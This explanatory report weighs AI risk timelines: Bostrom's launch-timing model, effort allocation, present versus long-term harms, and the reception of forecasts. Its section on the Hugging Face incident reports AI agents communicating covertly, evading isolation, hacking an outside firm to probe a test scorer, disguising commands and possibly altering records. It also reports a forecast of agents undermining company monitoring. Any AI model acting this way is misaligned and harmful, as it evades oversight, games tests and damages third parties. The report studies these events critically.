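Jones assumes that AI will arrive on a given date. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what date people should choose if they could. He thinks a superintelligence with the right aims could prevent most deaths, so he compares launching one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

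He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence brought everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching now gives people more years on average if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

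People could also wait while safety research reduces the risk, but some of them would die in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual death rate is m₀ before the launch (1 in 40) and m₁ after a successful one (1 in 1,400). If the result is zero or negative, the best time to launch is now. The table applies this formula and Bostrom's extensions of it to six cases. In the last two columns, people discount the future, so that a year of life counts for about 3% less with each year that they have to wait for it.

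| Risk today | Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | With 3% discounting | With 3% discounting, and life afterwards ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | None |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | None |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 2.8 years |

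If safety work makes very slow progress, waiting achieves little and leads to many deaths. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest delays make sense when progress is between these extremes and the starting risk is high.

Discounting usually lengthens the best delay before launch, because it reduces the value of the extra centuries of life but barely reduces the weight of the near-term risk of dying at the launch. If life afterwards would be much better, discounting can shorten the delay, since impatient people want the better life sooner. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, and life afterwards ten times as good, the best delay is 9.1 years without discounting and 4.1 years with it.

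Bostrom also expects a burst of progress in safety work once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help them. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years at that point, and in some it is worth moving faster beforehand. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests to the model, the best plan changes from a fixed launch date to a rule similar to an if-then commitment, under which people launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

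The model takes the rate of safety progress as given, but governments and companies can pay to raise it. If the risk starts at 50% and extra research makes it fall by 50% a year instead of 10%, the best delay before launch shrinks from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to 3%. So people who want the benefits of AI soon have a strong reason to fund safety research, whether they expect AGI in 2028 or 2040.

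Bostrom counts only the life-years of people who are already alive. He says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own, and he has told critics that it doesn't reflect his whole moral view. The critics objected that living people also care about their children and about whether humanity continues. One critic assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, that assumption would lengthen the delay from 9.4 years to almost 20 and cut the risk at launch to about 6%.

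Another critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows x to stand for the share of people who die. With x defined that way, the first formula implies that a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity would be worthwhile as long as the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Few people would accept this, so average life expectancy can't be the only thing that matters.

### Dividing effort between periods

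Whatever the total, someone has to decide which dates to prepare for. A simple rule gives each period a weight:

weight = probability × leverage × value of success

The probability is the chance that the milestone arrives in that period. Leverage is how much a unit of effort changes the outcome if the milestone arrives then, and the value of success is how good the future would be after success. In the example below, the numbers are invented and success is equally valuable in every period.

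| Milestone arrives | Probability | Leverage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 20% | 3 | 0.6 |
| 2029 to 2040 | 50% | 2 | 1.0 |
| After 2040 | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |

Effort does the most good if the milestone arrives before 2029, but the period from 2029 to 2040 still gets the most weight because the milestone is much more likely to arrive then. The years before 2029 would get the most weight only if their probability rose above about 29%, with the probabilities of the other two periods shrinking in proportion. Someone who accepts the November 2026 forecast would put the probability above 29%, while someone whose median estimate is in the 2040s would put it far below. So two people who agree about the danger and about what work is useful can still choose different projects.

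If 2028 ended without the milestone, the 20% chance of it arriving by then would drop to zero, and the chance of it arriving between 2029 and 2040 would rise to 62.5%. That period's weight would increase from 1.0 to 1.25, which is a reason to shift effort to it rather than stop working.

The weights only show where the first unit of effort does the most good. As more money and people go to one period, its best projects fill up and the next unit achieves less, so it makes sense to spread effort across periods. Someone replying to Valentine quoted a warning that even if everyone held the same, correct view of the probabilities, donors who each funded only the top few projects would together give nothing to slower projects that deserved some money, such as one that would succeed in 30 years but not in 10.

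### Do early dates offer more leverage?

The example assumed that effort achieves more if the milestone arrives early. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research group Forethought, questions this assumption. It compares how much good people could do in futures where AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each future is.

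People commonly give two reasons why effort would achieve most in the 2027 case. Fewer people and institutions would be working on the problem by then, so each could make more difference. The risk of an AI takeover would also be higher, so there would be more risk to remove. Forethought adds that people currently working on AI safety have close ties to the leading companies and would probably lose influence if governments took over the projects or if China moved ahead.

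A longer horizon gives money and expertise time to grow. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At that pace, it would be between two and six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Researchers would also understand the problem better, and AI might improve more gradually. In that case, people might have a long period in which they could hire AI systems that are about as capable as humans and still under control. Donors could then use far more money, because they could pay for as many AI workers as they liked without recruiting and training each one.

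Forethought thinks most people overlook the value of success, meaning how much good it does to prevent an AI takeover. Prevention does less good if a small group then seizes power, or if a war or engineered pandemic ruins the future. Two researchers each estimated the chance of avoiding several such failures, assuming that AI doesn't take over, and multiplied the results. One got 0.21 if AI arrives in 2027, 0.27 if it arrives in 2035 and 0.14 if it arrives in 2045. The other got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043 for the same years. Both thought a small group was more likely to seize power if AI arrived very early, and that authoritarian governments would have more influence if it arrived late.

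By these estimates, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case is worth as much as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. The authors think that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately may well achieve that larger reduction, and should concentrate on early dates. Donors should focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Jones's model leaves out this difficulty, since it assumes that a dollar achieves as much in a rushed five-year programme as in a twenty-year one. For work on making the future better once people have avoided a takeover, Forethought tentatively favours dates more than ten years away, when it thinks a takeover is less likely.

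The numbers are very uncertain. The authors call many of their inputs "illegible guesses" and say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day. The two sets of estimates also differ by a factor of three to five, though 2035 comes out best in both. The distinction between people who can start work now and donors who need time to spend is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on those estimates.

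The expected date also changes which measures are worth choosing:

- **Ready techniques.** Detailed plans for reducing risk with methods that already exist are most valuable if AI arrives soon. Later on, better methods may have replaced them.
- **New people.** Outreach to school and university students is worth much less if AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, because most of them would still be studying. By 2035 they could be experienced researchers.
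- **Junior politicians.** Supporting candidates for state office or minor national posts also pays off slowly. They need time to reach positions where they can influence national policy.
- **Institutions.** New organisations and large research projects need years to hire staff and learn what works. Building up AI safety research in China takes time too, and it would matter more if AI arrived later, when a Chinese company is more likely to be in the lead.
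- **Investments.** Donors who hold shares in today's leading AI companies would probably do best if AI arrived soon. With a longer wait, there is more chance of a crash, or of other companies overtaking the leaders.

Some work is useful whichever of these dates turns out to be right. Researchers who prepare for 2027 will still have their skills if nothing happens, and can turn to other problems. But the work for 2035 is slow, and some of it has to start before the early dates have passed.

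### Acting first on the earliest dates

One commenter who replied to Valentine defended the attention that very early dates receive. The commenter argued that if AGI arrives soon, now is the only time to act, whereas a reasonably sensible government will have time to respond if it arrives later. On this view, today's decisions should be based mainly on the possibility of an early arrival, even if one is unlikely.

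This is a good argument about work that can wait without losing much. We can see its limits by comparing how much each period would lose if people did nothing until 2029. In the invented example, the period before 2029 would lose its whole weight of 0.6. If the period from 2029 to 2040 lost a fifth of its weight, that would be only 0.2, so preparing for an early arrival should come first. But if most of the useful work for the later period were slow, and waiting lost more than 60% of the benefit, the later period would lose more, and preparing for it should come first.

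The argument also assumes that people will act sensibly later, and the commenter who made it was pessimistic about that. If governments are likely to keep ignoring the problem in the 2030s, people who want to change that have to start now. He also wondered whether it might be better to grieve for the futures in which AGI arrives very soon, though he wasn't comfortable telling others to stop raising the alarm. If nothing anyone does in the next year will help, urgency alone is not a reason to spend the year trying.

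Another commenter thought early forecasts get attention mainly because they are gripping. He argued that a person who wants to allocate effort well should first correct for that bias and then decide how much extra weight early dates deserve, because the bias from a good story is unlikely to match that weight. The first commenter agreed that coverage was skewed towards very early dates and wanted to help write detailed scenarios with later ones.

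### The pace of personal effort

People who work on AI risk also have to decide how hard to work and when. Valentine had proposed carrying on until 2028 and then reconsidering. One commenter thought this was exactly backwards. He wanted most people to take things easier in 2025 and work harder as AGI came closer, while a few kept going at full speed in case it arrived early. He made an exception for anyone who really believed the end was less than two years away. Another suggested, half in jest, that people who expected the world to end in 2030 or later should take a break in 2026 and then continue.

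A simple calculation shows why the two-year exception makes sense. Suppose someone working steadily does one unit of work a year. If she pushes herself, she does 1.25 units this year but is worn out and does only half a unit next year, for a total of 1.75 instead of 2. The extra effort is worthwhile only if there is more than a 50% chance that next year's work would come too late to matter. Someone who expects AGI in the 2030s should therefore keep a steady pace, and can take holidays without guilt.

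Saving energy for a final push only works if people can tell when AGI is near. Anthropic took months to recognise that its own progress had accelerated, and outsiders find out even later. Anyone who waits for a clear signal may start too late, which is a reason to have a few people working at full speed throughout.

Others rejected the idea of adjusting their effort to a date. One commenter said he had been working about as hard as he could since 2015, and would continue to if his forecast moved five years closer or fifteen years further away. He had become more productive by sorting out his own problems, and he thought effort made little difference to what he achieved. Another said it had taken him about ten years to get over his despair about the risk and about falling short of his own moral standards. He was happier and got more done afterwards, so he saw no reason for anyone to wait until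 2028 to relax.

One commenter in the discussion described a worse experience. A student he or she knew had planned to work on AI alignment and believed that everyone must work at full speed or die. The student took on far too much, had a complete breakdown and gave up on the goal. Another commenter thought that people burn out when their work stops feeling rewarding, as can happen when they keep failing at something very hard, and that long hours are not the real cause. If he is right, shorter hours would not help much, and people working on AI risk would need smaller goals that they could reach.

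These individual stories can't show how common burnout is among people who worry about AI. One commenter suggested finding out with a standard mood questionnaire or heart-rate data from smartwatches. Researchers could check whether people feel worse after becoming convinced of the danger, but nobody in the discussion reported having tried it.

The evidence on long hours is better for other kinds of work. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), the economist John Pencavel studied the records of British munitions workers in the First World War. Their output rose in step with their hours up to about 49 a week and more slowly after that, and at 70 hours they produced little more than at 56. Research is very different from munitions work, so the exact limits may not carry over. But someone who worked 70-hour weeks until 2028 because of an early forecast might get little extra done, even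 if the forecast was right.

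## Weighing present harms and long-term risks separately

An official who thinks a catastrophe by the end of 2028 is very unlikely still has to deal with AI-assisted fraud this year and with systems that companies may build in the 2030s. "Relax now" treats these as a single worry that should rise and fall with one forecast. The alternative is to assess each risk's probability, severity, time horizon and remedy separately.

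Suppose the official puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2028 at 1%. That doesn't change how often criminals clone voices to trick people out of their savings, or how many of those losses stricter checks by banks would prevent. Her estimate for the 2030s need not change either, because it depends on how capable AI will be by then and how well people will be able to control it.

Her reason for choosing 1% matters. If she expects dangerous AI to arrive after 2028, her estimate for the 2030s can stay high. If she thinks AI will never be able to do that much damage, she should also lower her estimate for every later decade. Doubts about AI's abilities are less reassuring about present harms, because some of these happen when a system works badly, such as when a face-recognition program confuses two people and police jail the wrong one.

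### What "near-term" and "long-term" leave unclear

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" make it harder to weigh present harms and long-term risks separately, because people use them inconsistently. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that researchers were using them to describe four different things: when the harm occurs, how capable the AI has to be, how certain the claim is, and how severe the harm would be. One guide they quote defines near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by how advanced the AI is.

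The answers to the four questions don't always go together, as these examples show:

| Risk | When the harm occurs | AI needed | Certainty | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrest after a false face match | Now | Existing systems | Documented | Grave for the person, limited in scale |
| Lasting inequality from biased hiring and lending software | Over decades | Existing systems | Plausible, hard to measure | Large, perhaps hard to reverse |
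| AI agents breaking into companies | Now | The best systems of 2026 | Documented | From minor to very large |
| Superintelligence escaping human control | Disputed | Far beyond existing systems | Disputed | Extreme and permanent |

Biased software is a problem with current AI, but its worst effects may come decades from now, so it doesn't fit neatly as either a present harm or a long-term risk. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting cases like this, along with effects five to ten years away.

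The labels "near-term" and "long-term" do not always match the order of events. People usually call discrimination in hiring a near-term issue, but the EU's duties for AI used in hiring begin in December 2027. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher, usually considered a long-term worry, at some point in 2027.

In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon, and concluded that it was no threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom, whom Etzioni was criticising, had never said that superhuman AI was imminent. Etzioni's argument was an early version of "relax now", and it had the same flaw, because a later arrival date does not by itself show that superhuman AI is safe.

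Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two sides really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, had expressed the second doubt by comparing worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars before anyone had set foot there. This doubt is a better reason for waiting than Etzioni's, because it would hold even if the danger were real. But it is weaker now than it was, as is the earlier claim that nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist.

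Two people could agree on all four answers and still choose different work because their moral views differ, and a forecast can't settle that disagreement. Someone who believes that we owe most to the worst-off may work on unfair software whatever the chance of extinction, while someone who gives future generations equal weight may prefer to work on reducing even a small risk of extinction.

### Who rejects extinction by 2030, and what they want instead

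The question became a public argument in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several people who disagreed with him still wanted stricter regulation.

The political scientist Ian Bremmer, writing for GZERO Media, advised readers to keep saving for retirement. He expects "crisis risks", events that could cause panic and even deaths but would not end civilisation. He mentioned uses of AI that Anthropic had disclosed, including Iranian attacks on American ships and Chinese surveillance of Uyghurs. He also fears a wave of attacks on websites that run on old code. He wants an independent international body to manage AI's systemic risks, much as central banks manage financial ones.

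In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day, but says he has never seen a convincing explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human. He thinks a decade of warnings about human extinction has mainly brought more investment to the leading AI companies, and that the resulting concentration of power is itself dangerous. Marcus has wanted regulation for years, and TerraDaily reported in 2023 that he had asked a US Senate hearing for a national or international agency to govern AI.

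In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport went further and denied that Anthropic or OpenAI could create superintelligence. As his title indicates, he still thinks the attempt could cause harm.

Marcus's main argument is about human extinction, which is narrower than this report's definition of catastrophe. An AI system could kill a tenth of humanity, or take permanent control and leave most people alive, even if it would be extremely hard to wipe out a species spread over every continent. Bremmer's objection that nobody has clearly explained how AI would end the world also applies only to the narrower event.

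Bremmer also points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares, which gave them a reason to make their products sound all-powerful. That justifies discounting what their executives say, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) argue in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that the executives may be trying to fool the public and that AI may also kill us all.

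Researchers who fear extinction also separate present risks from future ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Yet according to TheWrap, he thinks the risk from present models is low. He worries about a superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself. He and Bremmer could therefore agree about the risk from 2026 models, and both expect no catastrophe by 2028, but still disagree sharply about the risk by 2036.

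### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics think discussing extinction alongside present harms is a mistake because it draws attention away from those harms. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender named wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* warned that talk of extinction could distract regulators, the public and researchers. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes the editorial and asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk.

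Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They preregistered their hypotheses and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

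Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

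The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines. The p-values are corrected for the large number of tests, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| Rating | Experiment | Effect | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | First | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
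| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm without consistently making them less worried about immediate harm. In the first experiment, concern about immediate harm rose slightly. In the third, people in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms.

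The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small distracting effect but not with a fall of 0.42 points.

The experiments have clear limits. Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from seeing years of alarming coverage. They could also rate every risk highly, while a minister with one bill to introduce must choose which risk to address. Hoes was suitably careful in telling the University of Zurich that talk of long-term risk did not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

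Nobody has tested the effect on institutions as carefully as the effect on individuals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found the distraction argument largely unsupported, because as talk of extinction increased, attention to current harms did not fall and sometimes grew. But that attention might have grown more without the talk of extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reasonably concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

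### Shared budgets and shared remedies

The critics are right that institutions have limited time and money. An inspector who takes a week to check hiring software can't use that week to inspect an AI company's security. Officials can estimate the two risks separately, but they have to compare them to divide the budget. A low chance of catastrophe by 2028 then counts against emergency measures for that date. That low chance is no reason to spend less on AI risk as a whole, because the money might go to fighting fraud or preparing for the 2030s.

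Legislators face the same choice. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause work on advanced models until a federal regulator set safety rules. The ban would not address wrongful arrests. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which TheWrap also describes, would require developers to be able to shut down or suspend their models. That could help with a model attacking a company today or a more dangerous one later.

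When one measure reduces several risks, separate budgets can lead a government to reject it even though it is worth funding. Suppose that better monitoring of AI agents costs 10 units, prevents present harm worth 7 and reduces the expected loss from later catastrophes by 6. A cybercrime office that counts only the 7 would reject it, and so would a long-term risk office that counts only the 6. Together the benefits are worth 13, so the government should pay for it. If a later forecast cut the long-term benefit from 6 to 4, the total would be 11, still more than the cost.

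Incident reporting is probably the best example. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has a list of 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, including escapes from tests, invented results and actions users did not want. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The records would help companies fix today's products and show whether the behaviour becomes more serious as models improve.

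Security and audits can also address both present harms and long-term risks. Protecting models from theft hinders ordinary criminals now and anyone who would misuse a far more capable model later. An outside auditor can check for both present failures and signs of future danger, although testing for bias requires different expertise from testing whether a model avoids shutdown. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and others. Estimating the risks separately is compatible with that view, because separate assessments can still share staff and methods.

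### Harms that build on one another

Assessing the two separately has a deeper problem if present harms can combine into a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways AI could destroy civilisation or permanently ruin its prospects. In the "decisive" kind, a superintelligence with bad aims causes an abrupt disaster. In the "accumulative" kind, many smaller disruptions weaken society over years, until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived.

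Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a scenario set in 2040. Fake material has made public debate almost impossible, and household devices give criminals a way into important networks. Governments watch their citizens closely, and people censor themselves. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

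Kasirzadeh relies on systems analysis, the study of how parts of a larger whole affect one another. A superintelligence could disrupt almost everything directly, but in the slower case each AI system affects only some parts of society, and no single system plans the overall damage. The damage spreads because those parts depend on one another, and each failure leaves less capacity to repair the next.

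Estimating risks separately can miss how one makes another more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a major attack on power grids, a financial crash and a breakdown of public order each have a 10% chance of happening in a decade, and that society can recover from any two of them but not from all three. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1%. But if a grid attack raises the chance of a crash to 50%, and the two together raise the chance of a breakdown to 50%, the chance of all three is 2.5%, even if each still has a 10% chance overall. An analyst who estimated each risk correctly but assumed they were independent would underestimate the chance of collapse by a factor of 25.

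Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, as Covid-19 showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports her point that shocks can spread fast, but most economies later recovered, which suggests that connected societies can also repair themselves. She doesn't give her scenario a probability, and she says that researchers still need simulations and historical data to test the idea.

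Another objection is that such a complicated process is impossible to predict. Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity is a reason to build monitoring systems that look for early signs of instability. That is a reasonable answer for a regulator, who can act on warning signs without an exact forecast, but it is less helpful to someone who needs a number to compare with the risk from superintelligence.

AI could contribute to a collapse without being its only cause. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways in which existing systems could affect the danger from previously identified sources of existential risk. It does not estimate AI's net effect, which might be good if AI also helps people reduce those dangers.

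If Kasirzadeh is right, reducing fraud, surveillance or market instability also reduces the long-term risk, and officials should count that benefit. An uneventful 2028 would then be even less reassuring than in the earlier calculations, because her theory predicts years without a collapse while damage builds up. Her theory therefore needs other tests, such as whether power networks and markets recover more slowly from each new shock.

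The two kinds of risk call for different institutions. For a sudden disaster, Kasirzadeh suggests central control of the most advanced AI, with international monitoring like that used to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulating damage, she wants regulators in each sector to share information, as financial regulators do to find risks to the whole system. She would combine the two approaches, because a body that looks only for superintelligence could miss accumulating damage, and separate regulators for each sector could miss the connections between sectors.

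### The attack on Hugging Face

People on every side of this debate have used OpenAI's July 2026 accident as evidence. OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Investigators have since explained much of how it happened.

The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May, agents in training began leaving one another messages on an internal system. One OpenAI team noticed some of this activity late that month, but the people who handled a security problem on 5 July did not understand its significance. They rebuilt the system, which happened to delete the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate.

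The test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the new message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 took part in the attack.

Cotra, who helped METR and Redwood Research investigate, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the test's automated scorer. She had assumed they were trying to steal the answers, but they already had a general method for getting those. The agents had inferred from published descriptions of the test that the scorer would also check how they found each answer. OpenAI's version did not, so the break-in did not improve any scores.

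Cotra calls the attack a "major warning shot". Six months earlier, the typical public example of an AI system cheating on a test was a single agent editing the test or finding an answer file. In this attack, hundreds of agents cooperated, and some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. About 7% of the transcripts investigators studied contained commands disguised as other commands. Cotra judges the incident "more than 50% of the way" from the earlier cases to a full AI takeover, by which she means how serious the behaviour had become, not the probability of a takeover.

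She expects that within about six months, by roughly the end of February 2027, the best agents will be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then interfere with the company's monitoring and the training of later models, and eventually control its AI development. The six-month estimate applies only to the first step, and to whether agents could take it rather than whether they will. Even so, the forecast is unusually useful because people can start checking it long before the end of 2028.

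Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks this is the wrong story. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames the company for neglecting basic engineering that would have prevented the attack. She says talk of machines with their own intentions helps OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its products seem unstoppable. Olson (2026) similarly argues in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that words such as "wanting" and "understanding" carry assumptions about sentience and distract from human failures.

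The record supports much of this criticism. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. A commenter under Cotra's post asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on a machine with no internet connection. Another doubted that "rogue agency" was the best description, since sending messages and hiding information can simply be useful ways to complete a task.

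The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly, small faults will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresees. If the attack was an accident of this kind, better engineering would make the next one less likely but could not rule it out.

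Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argued in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that AI companies are responsible for what their models do but don't fully control them. These claims seem compatible, and OpenAI's own findings support both. It reports that complex cheating became more common during training, which then reinforced it. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face but would not have removed the model's tendency to cheat.

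The attack counts as a present harm regardless of anyone's views on extinction, if present harms and long-term risks are assessed separately. The agents took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's systems. The damage was far from catastrophic, and the remedies are mostly familiar, such as isolating tests properly and making companies answer for the harm they cause.

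The attack also affects estimates of long-term risk, and this is where the two sides differ. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that companies will lose control of much more capable systems. If an attack like this was twice as likely in a world where that will happen as in one where it won't, the estimate should rise to about 18%. If it was only 1.2 times as likely, the estimate should rise to about 12%. Khlaaf's explanation gives some reason to choose the lower ratio, since careless engineering could have produced the attack even if advanced AI will be easy to control. But her explanation is not entirely reassuring, because a company that neglects basic precautions now may also neglect them when its models are more dangerous.

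The public evidence doesn't yet show which ratio is better. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the training in May and June, and Cotra could not rule out that agents succeeded in altering their records after 13 July. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, which would help show how much of the problem lay in the models themselves.

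OpenAI has responded with stricter isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its agents' written reasoning. Khlaaf and Cotra could both support those measures. Limits on what models can do are harder to agree on, because they can hinder defenders as well as attackers. Newton reports that Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to defend itself against an attack that was already under way, because the US government had required their makers to restrict the models' cybersecurity abilities. It used Chinese models instead.

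## What missed dates do to credibility and policy

Most officials can't judge AI risk for themselves, so they have to decide whose warnings to trust. Many people who worry about AI fear ending up like the shepherd boy in Aesop's fable, who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when there was a real wolf. The "crying wolf" argument says that the public hears a date for danger from AI as a firm prediction, so if the date passes without a disaster, people trust the forecaster less and ignore the next warning, even if it is correct.

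A missed date could damage the credibility of someone whose forecast was reasonable. A person who sees a 20% chance of disaster by a certain date also sees an 80% chance that the date will pass without one. If the public treats every such outcome as a failed prediction, she will usually lose credibility for giving an honest estimate.

### How *AI 2027* became a prediction

There is good evidence for the first step. In the introduction to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called the scenario their best guess and said that being concrete meant depicting one of many possible futures. They also wrote two endings, one of them hopeful. But the team's longer median timelines appeared in a separate blog post. The team added a note about them to the introduction, "to prevent misunderstandings", only on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

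By then many readers had taken the title literally. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) read the scenario as a prediction that superintelligence would almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. That reading leaves out the hopeful ending and the authors' doubts about the date.

The title also had advantages. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wrote the scenario because they knew of no good ones that followed events all the way through. A vivid story with a year in its title attracts people who would never open a report on probability distributions. US Vice President JD Vance seemed to refer to the scenario in an interview in May 2025, a month after it came out. A more cautious title might not have attracted that audience.

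Better wording would not prevent every misunderstanding. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who follows the subject closely, recorded a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thought AI would probably kill everyone within a few years (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo immediately corrected him, saying that people would probably lose control to AI in a couple of years unless the companies slowed down substantially, but that he did not think it likely that everyone would be dead by then.

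### How newspapers postponed the end of the world

When the AI Futures Project published later dates in December 2025, several news outlets reported that it had put off the apocalypse. Hungary's Qubit ran the headline *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), which means roughly "AI isn't developing fast enough, so the end of the world must be postponed". In Romania, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reported that the end would come later.

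In Croatia, Bug's headline, *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027*, claimed that Kokotajlo had predicted AI would destroy humanity by 2027. tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* also put 2027 in its headline, although the article said that people die in mid-2030, and only in one of the possible endings. Antena 3, relaying the same story from the Guardian, gave the mid-2030s.

The new forecast's model covered only AI's abilities and gave no date for human extinction. Some reporters also emphasized that omission, and Bug ran a subheading saying that AI destruction was no longer predicted. But readers could not tell from the missing date whether Kokotajlo was less worried.

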